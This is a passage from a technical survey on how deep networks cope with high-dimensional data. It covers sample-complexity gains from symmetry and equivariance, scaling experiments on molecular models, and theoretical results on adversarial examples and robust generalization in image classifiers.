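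In the bump argument for the worst-case rate, if the boundary is invariant to 1,024 shifts, its bumps come in sets of up to 1,024 copies, and one example inside a bump determines the direction of every bump in its set. But the number of sets still grows exponentially with d. With d = 1,024 and β = 2, the error is proportional to n^(−2/1,025), where n is the number of examples, so multiplying n by 1,024 reduces the error by only about 1.3%. Halving the error would take about 10¹⁵⁴ times as many examples.

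The full gain may also appear only in very large samples. Bietti and colleagues compared two groups that act on 12 coordinates. One shifts coordinates within six blocks of two and has 64 members, and the other shifts them within two blocks of six and has 36. The gain from the larger group took more samples to appear. Many of its members swap only one or two pairs of coordinates, so the transformed copy of an example is too similar to the original to add much information.

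A continuous symmetry can do more. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, proved that the dimension in the exponent becomes

dimension of the inputs − dimension of the group + s,

where s is the smallest dimension, over all inputs, of the set of transformations that leave an input unchanged. The "dimension of the group" is the number of continuous parameters needed to specify a transformation. Rotations in ordinary space have three, and so do shifts. Two clouds of points that differ only by a rotation and a shift count as the same input, so a cloud of m points has 3m − 6 effective dimensions instead of 3m.

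Rotation in the space of all 1,024 pixel values is the extreme case. The rotation group has 523,776 dimensions, but 522,753 of them leave a given input unchanged. The effective dimension is therefore 1,024 − 523,776 + 522,753 = 1. The label can depend only on the input's distance from the origin, and if the boundary is a single sphere, a learner only has to find its radius.

Tahmasebi and Jegelka's theorem is about estimating smooth functions from noisy values. The table applies the same gains to the worst-case rate for boundaries, with β = 2.

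| Input | Built-in symmetry | Examples for error 0.01, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| 32 by 32 image | None | 10^1,025 |
| 32 by 32 image | 1,024 shifts | 10^1,022 |
| 32 by 32 image | All rotations of pixel space | 100 |
| 20 points in space | None | 10⁶¹ |
| 20 points in space | Rotations and shifts | 10⁵⁵ |
| 20 points in space | Reordering the points | 4 × 10⁴² |
| 20 points in space | All of these | 4 × 10³⁶ |

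Twenty points can be reordered in 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, and dividing the number of examples by this factor saves more here than removing the six dimensions of rotations and shifts. The saving from reordering is the same at every accuracy, but the saving from rotations and shifts grows from a factor of 10⁶ at an error of 0.01 to 10⁹ at 0.001. It would exceed the saving from reordering at an error slightly below one in a million.

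Real image labels have far less than full rotation symmetry. Rotations of pixel space mix the values of unrelated pixels, and labels that were invariant to all these rotations would be the same for any two images whose squared pixel values have the same sum. Turning a picture in its own plane has only one parameter, so invariance to it removes only one of the 1,024 dimensions.

### Small deformations

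Image labels also have an approximate symmetry under small deformations. Slightly stretching one part of a cat and squeezing another rarely changes the label, and there are far more such deformations than shifts. A large deformation can change the label even when no small one does, so the theorems on exact invariance don't apply directly.

Bietti and colleagues modelled deformations as rearrangements of d pixels in a row. In their smallest non-trivial model, neighbouring pixels may swap order or move up to three places apart. There are at least 1.714^d such rearrangements, or about 10²⁴⁰ for d = 1,024. They proved that stability to these rearrangements can reduce the number of examples needed by a factor exponential in d, though smaller than the number of rearrangements. The model allows local shuffling, which differs slightly from smooth stretching.

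Even such a large gain doesn't remove the curse of dimensionality. Making the sample effectively 10²⁴⁰ times as large would reduce the worst-case error with β = 2 by a factor of only about three. Bietti and colleagues concluded that efficient learning may need further assumptions, such as local connections or hierarchical composition.

Leonardo Petrini's 2023 thesis, *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, found that trained networks' invariance to small deformations correlated strongly with lower test error on image tasks. Convolutional networks became more invariant during training, while fully connected networks became less so. The correlation doesn't prove that invariance causes the lower error, since a better architecture could improve both. But the opposite trends suggest that training can exploit this symmetry only if the architecture suits it.

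The thesis also found that shallow fully connected networks can learn to ignore irrelevant directions in the input space, such as a coordinate that doesn't affect the label. But they can do poorly when the irrelevant change is a rotation or a deformation, and a kernel method, which doesn't adapt its features to the data, may then do better.

### Learning an unknown symmetry

A deep network may be able to learn a symmetry that its designers did not build in. *How DNNs Break the Curse of Dimensionality* (Jacot, Choi and Wen, 2024) describes this as learning a composition, f(x) = h(g(x)), where g gives the same value to all inputs that are equivalent under the symmetry, and h computes the answer from that value. For rotation invariance, g(x) can be ‖x‖². A designer who knows the symmetry can fix g and train only h, but otherwise the network has to learn both.

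Suppose that g turns d inputs into m numbers and has ν_g derivatives of bounded average size, and that h has ν_h. Jacot and colleagues proved that a suitable deep network can achieve a squared error of order n^(−p), where p is the smallest of

1/2, 2ν_g/(2ν_g + d + 3) and 2ν_h/(2ν_h + m + 3).

In one experiment, g maps 15 inputs to 3 numbers and has 8 derivatives, while h has 2. The theorem gives an exponent of p = 0.4, so reducing the error tenfold takes about 300 times as many examples. For a method that treats f as a single function of 15 variables with two derivatives, the exponent is 4/19, and the same reduction takes about 56,000 times as many.

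The proof considers a chain of shallow networks, each of which may be very wide but passes only a few numbers to the next. Its measure of complexity is

R = ρ₁ρ₂⋯ρ_L × Σ (F_ℓ/ρ_ℓ)·√(d_ℓ + d_(ℓ−1)),

where ρ_ℓ is the steepest slope of the ℓ-th shallow network, F_ℓ is a measure of its weights related to Barron's constant, and d_ℓ is the number of outputs it passes on. If the training error is small enough, the test error is at most of order R/√n. The number of hidden units does not appear, so a network can be very wide and still need few examples.

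Jacot and colleagues tested the predicted exponents on random functions with chosen numbers of derivatives. On some of these tasks, deep networks improved faster with more data than shallow networks or kernel methods did, and the advantage was largest when h was rough and g smooth. The exponents fitted the data best without the "+3" terms, which may be an artefact of the proof. The bound was about 10 million times too large, though it fell with n at roughly the right rate.

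The theorem assumes infinitely wide networks and training that finds the lowest possible value of the error plus a penalty on R. Finding that minimum is hard in general, and the experiments instead used ordinary training with a standard penalty on the squared weights. The theorem also requires g to be very smooth when the input has many dimensions. For an input with 1,024 coordinates, p reaches 1/2 only if g has at least 514 derivatives. The function ‖x‖² meets this requirement because it has derivatives of every order, but the inner function for another symmetry might not.

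This account applies best to continuous symmetries, because the gain comes from m being much smaller than d. The 1,024 shifts of an image do not reduce the dimension, so even if a network learned them perfectly, h would still be a function on a 1,024-dimensional space.

### Built-in symmetry at scale

If networks can learn symmetries, building them in might matter less as data and computing power grow. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, encouraged this view in 2024 by succeeding without an equivariant architecture.

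Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues tested the idea in *Does equivariance matter at scale?* (2024), using simulations of colliding rigid objects. They compared an ordinary transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with a version that was equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in space. Both models had to predict where each object would be at the next moment. The equivariant model had about half the loss at every level of training computation tested, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations.

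Under the fitted scaling law, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its loss. But this comparison counts arithmetic operations, and models with the same count could differ in training time by as much as a factor of 10. The equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently, so much of the equivariant model's advantage could disappear in practice. The two models improved at similar rates as computation increased, with no clear sign that the gap was closing or widening.

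The equivariant model's advantage over an ordinary transformer trained without augmentation was much larger on small data sets. Augmentation closed this gap when training passed over the data thousands of times. When every example was new, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant model was still better with the same amount of computation.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained networks on up to 34 million examples to predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms. The loss fell as a power of both data and computation, but the exponents differed between architectures, and the gap between them widened with scale.

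| Architecture | Data exponent | Computation exponent | Reduction in loss from 1,000 times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rotation symmetry | 0.31 | 0.14 | 2.7-fold |
| Equivariant, using vectors | 0.39 | 0.17 | 3.3-fold |
| Based on distances and angles | 0.50 | 0.26 | 5.8-fold |
| Equivariant, using higher-order tensors | 0.75 | 0.40 | 16-fold |

The ordering was the same for training time as for arithmetic operations. Neither augmentation nor an extra training penalty for breaking the symmetry changed the unconstrained network's computation exponent.

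Removing dimensions can't explain such large differences. Accounting for rotations removes only three of the 57 coordinates that a 20-atom molecule has after centring. With β = 2, this would raise the exponent for squared error by about 5%, but the measured data exponent more than doubled. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also concluded that symmetry may do more than reduce the dimension. However, their architectures differ in other ways, such as how many atoms contribute to each internal message. Using higher-order tensors in the best architecture improved its computation exponent further, even though every version had the same rotation symmetry. At least part of the gain must therefore come from richer geometric features.

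A different measurement suggests that ordinary networks have little left to gain from built-in symmetry. In *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025) rotated molecules, made predictions with ordinary networks and rotated the predictions back. A perfectly equivariant network would give the same answer for every rotation. For squared error, the loss splits exactly into the error of the average answer and the variance of the answers around it. On three molecular tasks, the variance fell to at most 2% of the loss within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. It later rose again in some cases, reaching about 6% in one part of a protein-generation task. Since equivariant networks can be 10 to 100 times slower, Shen and colleagues argued that ordinary ones may reach a lower loss in the same computing time.

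A small variance shows that averaging a trained network's answers over rotations would help little. Building in the symmetry could still help more, because it could also reduce the error of the average answer. Mei and colleagues proved that, for kernels trained without augmentation, the two benefits can differ greatly. Similarly, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found that averaging an unconstrained neural network's predictions improved the loss by a constant factor but left the exponent unchanged.

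Other recent results are also mixed. *Do we need equivariant models for molecule generation?* (2025) found that augmentation made an ordinary network nearly equivariant even with only 11,000 training molecules, 1% of the full collection. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) trained an ordinary transformer to make its internal features equivariant, which worked better than augmentation as data and models grew. But in *Zatom-1* (2026), a fully equivariant version of a molecular model learned faster and reached better validation scores than the ordinary version. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* found that the learned equivariance of image models was weaker on new data than on their training data, whereas an exact built-in symmetry holds for every input.

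These experiments on scale mostly concern physical systems, whose symmetries are exact. *Platonic Transformers* (2025) tested built-in rotational symmetry on CIFAR-10, where most photographs are upright and the classifier does not need to be invariant to rotation. The symmetry still improved accuracy over a standard image transformer, and the largest symmetry groups did best. This is probably because edges and object parts appear at many angles even in upright photographs, so a network that shares weights across rotations can learn each pattern once and recognise it at other angles.

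## Correct labels near every point, 2013–2026

Symmetry, composition and low intrinsic dimension help explain how a classifier can reach a low average error. But a classifier that labels almost every input correctly can still have a class boundary very close to most of them. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that for every network and image they tried, they found a nearly identical image that the network classified differently. They called these altered images adversarial examples.

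One network for handwritten digits mislabelled only 1.64% of new images. Yet changes averaging 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, were enough to make it mislabel every training image. Larger random noise, 0.1 per pixel, caused no errors on the same images.

The difference comes from the direction of the change. In a 784-pixel image, a change of 0.058 per pixel moves the image a straight-line distance of about 1.6. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel moves it farther, 2.8, but in a random direction, so it typically brings the image only about 0.1 closer to any particular flat boundary. Random noise can therefore miss a boundary that is close in one direction, whereas robust error takes every direction into account.

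### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied this effect where the correct boundary is known. They drew inputs from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and labeled each input by its sphere. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones.

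But from a typical point on the inner sphere, a search could find an error only 0.18 away, on the same sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The distance to the nearest error varied little from point to point, so roughly 50% of points had an error within 0.18 (the robust error at r = 0.18), even though the error rate on random points was too small to measure. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

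Most of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, whichever point we choose as the pole. In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045, in size. Suppose a classifier mislabels 1% of the sphere. By a classical theorem, these errors are farthest from the other points, on average, when they form a cap around a pole. A cap containing 1% of the sphere reaches down to about 2.33 × 0.045 = 0.10 above the equator, so a typical point is only about 0.10 from the nearest error.

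The average distance to the nearest error is at most about z/√d, where d is the number of dimensions and the error rate equals the probability that a normally distributed value is more than z standard deviations above its mean. In 500 dimensions, increasing the distance from 0.1 to 0.2 requires reducing the error rate from about 1.3% to four in a million. Even an error rate of one in 10 million limits the distance to 0.23. Gilmer and colleagues measured three architectures, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters, and all came close to this limit. Changing the architecture therefore helps on this task only if it lowers the error rate. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) applies the same geometry to any class that takes up enough of a sphere.

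A network can avoid the problem by making no errors at all. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network whose hidden units square their weighted sums. After a rotation of the coordinates, its boundary is the ellipsoid

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1,

which separates the spheres perfectly if every coefficient is between 1/1.3² = 0.59 and 1. With 50 million training points, all 500 coefficients ended up in this range. With one million, the network still made no errors on 20 million new points, but at least 325 coefficients were outside the range. A random point has a small value in every coordinate, so the wrong coefficients nearly cancel out. A point far along the axis of a wrong coefficient gets the wrong label, but such points are extremely rare.

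Ordinary training does not necessarily remove these errors. Gilmer and colleagues set all of the same network's coefficients to correct values, then trained it further. The average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps they could find errors again. Training minimises the average loss, which can fall even as the loss on the worst inputs rises.

The limit does not apply directly to images, which vary much more in some directions than in others. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contains 1% of the images, yet the average distance from an image to the region is 6.59. For a convolutional network with a similar error rate, 0.7%, the average distance from an image to the nearest error was only 1.3. The geometry of these images would therefore allow a much more robust classifier that makes about as many errors.

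### Covering the neighbourhood of the data

The errors on the spheres are possible inputs. But when data lie on a k-dimensional surface in a space of much higher dimension d, most small changes lead off the surface. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, point out that a robust classifier must be correct throughout a d-dimensional tube of radius r around the surface.

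Adversarial training teaches a network to give the correct label throughout a ball of radius r around each training example. Even if it succeeds completely, the balls may fill very little of the tube. One of Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's examples has two parallel squares of side 20, one for each class. With r = 1, the balls around a grid of 225 examples on each square cover the squares, but in 500 dimensions they fill at most 0.7% of the tube.

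The difference is much greater on surfaces of higher dimension. In the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, about 2 × 10¹⁴ balls of radius r are enough to cover a flat 30-dimensional piece of surface with sides of length r. Comparing volumes shows that covering the tube around that piece takes at least 10⁴⁰ balls of the same radius.

A learner may still need fewer than 10⁴⁰ examples, because it may also give correct labels outside the balls. A nearest-neighbour classifier does so on the two squares, because an input that moves straight off one square keeps the same nearest example until it is about halfway to the other. In Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's experiments, this classifier made no errors with 450 examples. Adversarially trained networks remained vulnerable even with 6,498, and became more so as the number of dimensions increased.

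Nearest neighbours work here because a two-dimensional square is easy to sample densely. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) points out that nearest neighbours fail even on unaltered inputs from the concentric spheres, where k is 499. A random point on the outer sphere is typically 1.84 from another point on that sphere but only 1.64 from a point on the inner one.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also showed that robustness can require a boundary with many more facets. A boundary that separates the two spheres in 500 dimensions without errors only has to stay between radii 1 and 1.3. Their argument, applied to these radii, shows that this takes at least 10⁴¹ facets. A boundary that is correct at every point within 0.1 of either sphere must stay between radii 1.1 and 1.2, which takes at least 10¹⁸¹. They concluded that robustness can require larger networks. But the increase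 can be small, since the folding network needs about 5,500 units for the first task and 7,000 for the second.

### Gaps between real classes

A robust classifier can exist only if the classes are far enough apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the gaps between classes in four image collections. It defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table compares the smallest distance between training images of different classes with the change that robustness tests usually allow.

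| Collection | Usual limit on change | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two collections also contain a few duplicated or very noisy images, which Yang and colleagues set aside. In every row, the distance is more than twice the limit. If two classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class stays correct when an input moves by less than r. Yang and colleagues concluded that a classifier can be both robust and accurate on such data. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) found similar gaps in 11 of 13 other data sets after removing at most 17% of the examples, but it counted gaps as small as about 10⁻⁵.

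These are distances between samples, and the classes themselves may be closer. The highest estimate of CIFAR-10's dimension is 26. If two classes overlapped on a surface of that dimension, the smallest distance between n examples of each would shrink only as n^(−2/26), so halving it would take 8,192 times as many images. A clear gap among 50,000 images is therefore weak evidence of a gap between the classes, though it does show that very close pairs are rare.

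The nearest-class rule also requires knowing every possible member of each class. Yang and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists for separated classes, but not that a network of reasonable size can represent it or that a learner can find it from a reasonable number of examples.

### Robustness on the training data

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that a ReLU network of moderate size can be robust on its training data. If the N training examples have d dimensions and well-separated classes, some network with about Nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, correctly classifies every point in a ball around each example. For CIFAR-10, Nd is about 150 million.

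Fitting the examples alone takes about N parameters or fewer. Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved that robust fitting requires more capacity, as measured by VC dimension. A family of classifiers that can robustly fit any N separated points, with any labels, has a VC dimension of at least order Nd, while order N log N is enough for ordinary fitting. A deep network's VC dimension can grow almost as the square of its number of parameters, so the result doesn't rule out robust fitting with about √(Nd) parameters, which is only about 12,000 for CIFAR-10.

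The product Nd also appears in the law of robustness, which Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021. As Li and colleagues summarise it, a network with p parameters that fits N examples must somewhere have a slope of at least about

√(Nd/p).

With p = N, this is √d, or 55 for CIFAR-10. Keeping the slope below a fixed limit takes about Nd parameters. When the slope is steep, a small change in the input can cause a large change in the score.

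The law assumes that inputs are spread out as on a high-dimensional sphere, where every set that is not too small is close to almost every point. It also applies only when the network fits noise in the labels. For example, the concentric spheres have noiseless labels, so the folding network can fit any number of examples with 7,000 units, and its slope does not grow with N.

The law also does not cover robust error on new inputs. A network with a gentle slope everywhere can still put its boundary in the wrong place, while a steep slope far from all the data does no harm.

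### Robustness on new inputs

Li and colleagues proved a much larger lower bound for new inputs. A network may need exp(Ω(d)) parameters to get its robust error below a fixed constant, even if a flat boundary separates the classes perfectly.

Their proof resembles the argument with up-or-down bumps. They place one input at each point of a grid with K points along each of the first d − 1 coordinates, then move each input very slightly along the last coordinate, up if its label is positive and down if negative. A flat boundary at the original height classifies every input correctly, whatever the labels, and a learner can find it easily. Inputs with different labels are also well separated, because they are at different grid points.

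But a tiny change in the last coordinate can put any input on that flat boundary. After that, only the input's position in the grid indicates its label, so a robust classifier has to store the label of nearly every grid point. With K = 10 and d = 20, there are 10¹⁹ grid points and 2^(10¹⁹) ways to label them. Li and colleagues showed that if networks of a given size can handle every labelling with at most 10% robust error, then a somewhat larger network has a VC dimension of at least 5% of the number of grid points. The VC dimension grows only polynomially with the number of parameters, so the number of parameters must be exponential in d.

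The resulting bound is about K^((d−1)/6) parameters. Ignoring constants, this is about 1,500 for d = 20, but 10⁵¹² for the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image. The bound is low for d = 20 because it allows parameters of unlimited precision. If each parameter has 32 bits, counting the possible settings of the network raises the bound to about 10¹⁷ parameters.

Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, used nearly the same construction to study how many examples robust learning needs. They proved that for any sample size n, there are classification tasks with about log₂ n + 7 input coordinates on which every learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51%, even though a linear classifier solves each task perfectly. For a million examples, 27 coordinates are enough. The first 26 can form 67 million patterns of signs, and the examples include labels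 for at most 1.5% of them. The learner has to guess the rest, because a robust classifier can't rely on the last coordinate.

They also proved that if inputs lie in a d-dimensional cube of side 1 and some classifier is robust to changes of up to δ in every coordinate, then a nearest-neighbour classifier needs at most 37·⌈1/δ⌉^d examples to reach 99% robust accuracy against changes half as large. A number of examples exponential in d is therefore sufficient in general and necessary in the worst case.

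Like the bump argument, both lower bounds concern the hardest tasks in a large class, where the labels follow no rule. The labels of the concentric spheres do follow a rule, and the network with squared units learned a perfect boundary from 50 million examples. Robustness takes exponential resources when the labels are irregular apart from patterns in small features that a robust classifier can't use. The theorems don't establish whether image labels are irregular in this way.

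The bounds are smaller for data with low intrinsic dimension, but they still grow exponentially with that dimension. For data on a k-dimensional surface, Li and colleagues proved that exp(O(k)) parameters are enough, apart from a factor of log d in the exponent, and that exp(Ω(k)) can be necessary. The upper bound applies only to altered inputs that stay on the surface, so it doesn't cover the changes Khoury and Hadfield-Menell study, which move inputs off it.

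The lower bound for surfaces is also weak at realistic distances. If the classes are a distance s apart, it is about

(s·√(d/k))^(−k/2).

This lower bound on network size grows exponentially with k only if the distance s is smaller than √(k/d), which is 0.09 for CIFAR-10 with k = 26. Yang and colleagues measured a distance of 0.212, at which the bound is below 1, so the theorem does not rule out even a very small robust network.

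### The largest error at any input

A related problem is estimating a numerical function or the probability of a label. The network's uniform error, which is its largest error at any input, limits how wrong a classifier's boundary can be. Suppose a network estimates the log-odds of a positive label, which are zero on the best boundary, with a uniform error of 0.5. It then agrees with the best classifier wherever the true log-odds are above 0.5 or below −0.5, including at altered inputs.

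Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks*, proved in June 2026 that ReLU networks can do badly by this measure even when their average error falls at the optimal rate. For the network that minimises squared error on n noisy observations, the worst-case uniform error can fall no faster than

n^(−1/(d+1)),

however smooth the true function is. With d = 20, reducing this error tenfold takes 10²¹ times as many observations. The theorem covers networks above a certain size and assumes that their slopes stay bounded, so extreme steepness is not the cause.

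A ReLU network can have a small mean squared error and still be far off at some points, because it can form a narrow spike that adds little to the average. A spike of height h with a slope of about 1 has a base about h wide. With d inputs, it occupies a volume of about h^d and adds only about h^(d+2) to the mean squared error. A mean squared error of 1/n, where n is the number of observations, therefore allows a spike of height n^(−1/(d+2)), which is 0.53 for 20 inputs and a million observations.

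Smoother networks can avoid such spikes. Ding and colleagues studied activation functions with derivatives of every order, such as SiLU, which equals x/(1 + e^(−x)). If the true function is a composition of functions, the uniform error over n observations falls nearly as fast as n^(−γ/(2γ+2)), where γ is the smallest ratio of smoothness to number of inputs among the component functions. For components with two inputs and smoothness β = 2, this is about n^(−1/4), so reducing the error tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many observations, whatever the input dimension. They proved a similar bound for logistic regression, which estimates the log-odds.

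The improvement depends on a strong assumption. Ding and colleagues consider only networks whose derivatives of every order stay within fixed limits, which ordinary training does not enforce, and they assume that one of these networks is the best approximation to the true function. They also assume that inputs occur throughout the cube with a positive minimum density, which is not true of images on a low-dimensional surface.

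Their simulations used a function of eight inputs, between 512 and 2,048 observations, and networks with four layers of four units. The estimated power of n at which the uniform error fell ranged from 0.18 to 0.30 for ReLU networks, from 0.22 to 0.37 for ordinary SiLU networks, and from 0.42 to 0.50 for SiLU networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The simulations did not include ReLU networks with skip connections, so those connections, rather than smoothness, may account for much of the largest improvement.

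### Robust accuracy and the amount of data

Li and colleagues note that adversarial training can reach nearly 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training set, while robust error on new images remains high. Yang and colleagues found the same kind of gap between training and new data and attributed it to current training methods. Adding dropout narrowed the gap in some of their experiments. Li and colleagues conjectured instead that practical networks are too small to represent a robust boundary.

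Prach and Lampert tested a third explanation, that there is too little training data. They used networks whose output can never change by more than the input does. If such a network scores one class far enough above the others, it is guaranteed to give every nearby input the same label. Most of their tests allowed a total change of 36/255, or 0.14, which is less than changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by one brightness step out of 255.

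More training data reliably increased robust accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The networks could fit their training data robustly, and they could classify new images accurately when robustness was not required. They struggled only when they had to be robust on new images. Prach and Lampert also cite an earlier comparison in which robust networks with very different computing and memory requirements reached similar robust accuracy. These findings suggest that the main limit is a shortage of data rather than of parameters or computation. Li and colleagues' explanation could still be right, because being robust on every new image might take far more parameters than fitting the training data robustly.

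Prach and Lampert also found a counterpart in CIFAR-10 to the last coordinate in their theorem. The images differ only slightly in some directions of the input space, yet a network given only those directions can classify them accurately. A robust classifier can't use such small differences, so it has to rely on larger features whose relation to the label is harder to learn. People label these images accurately despite small changes, which Prach and Lampert take as evidence that an accurate and robust classifier exists.
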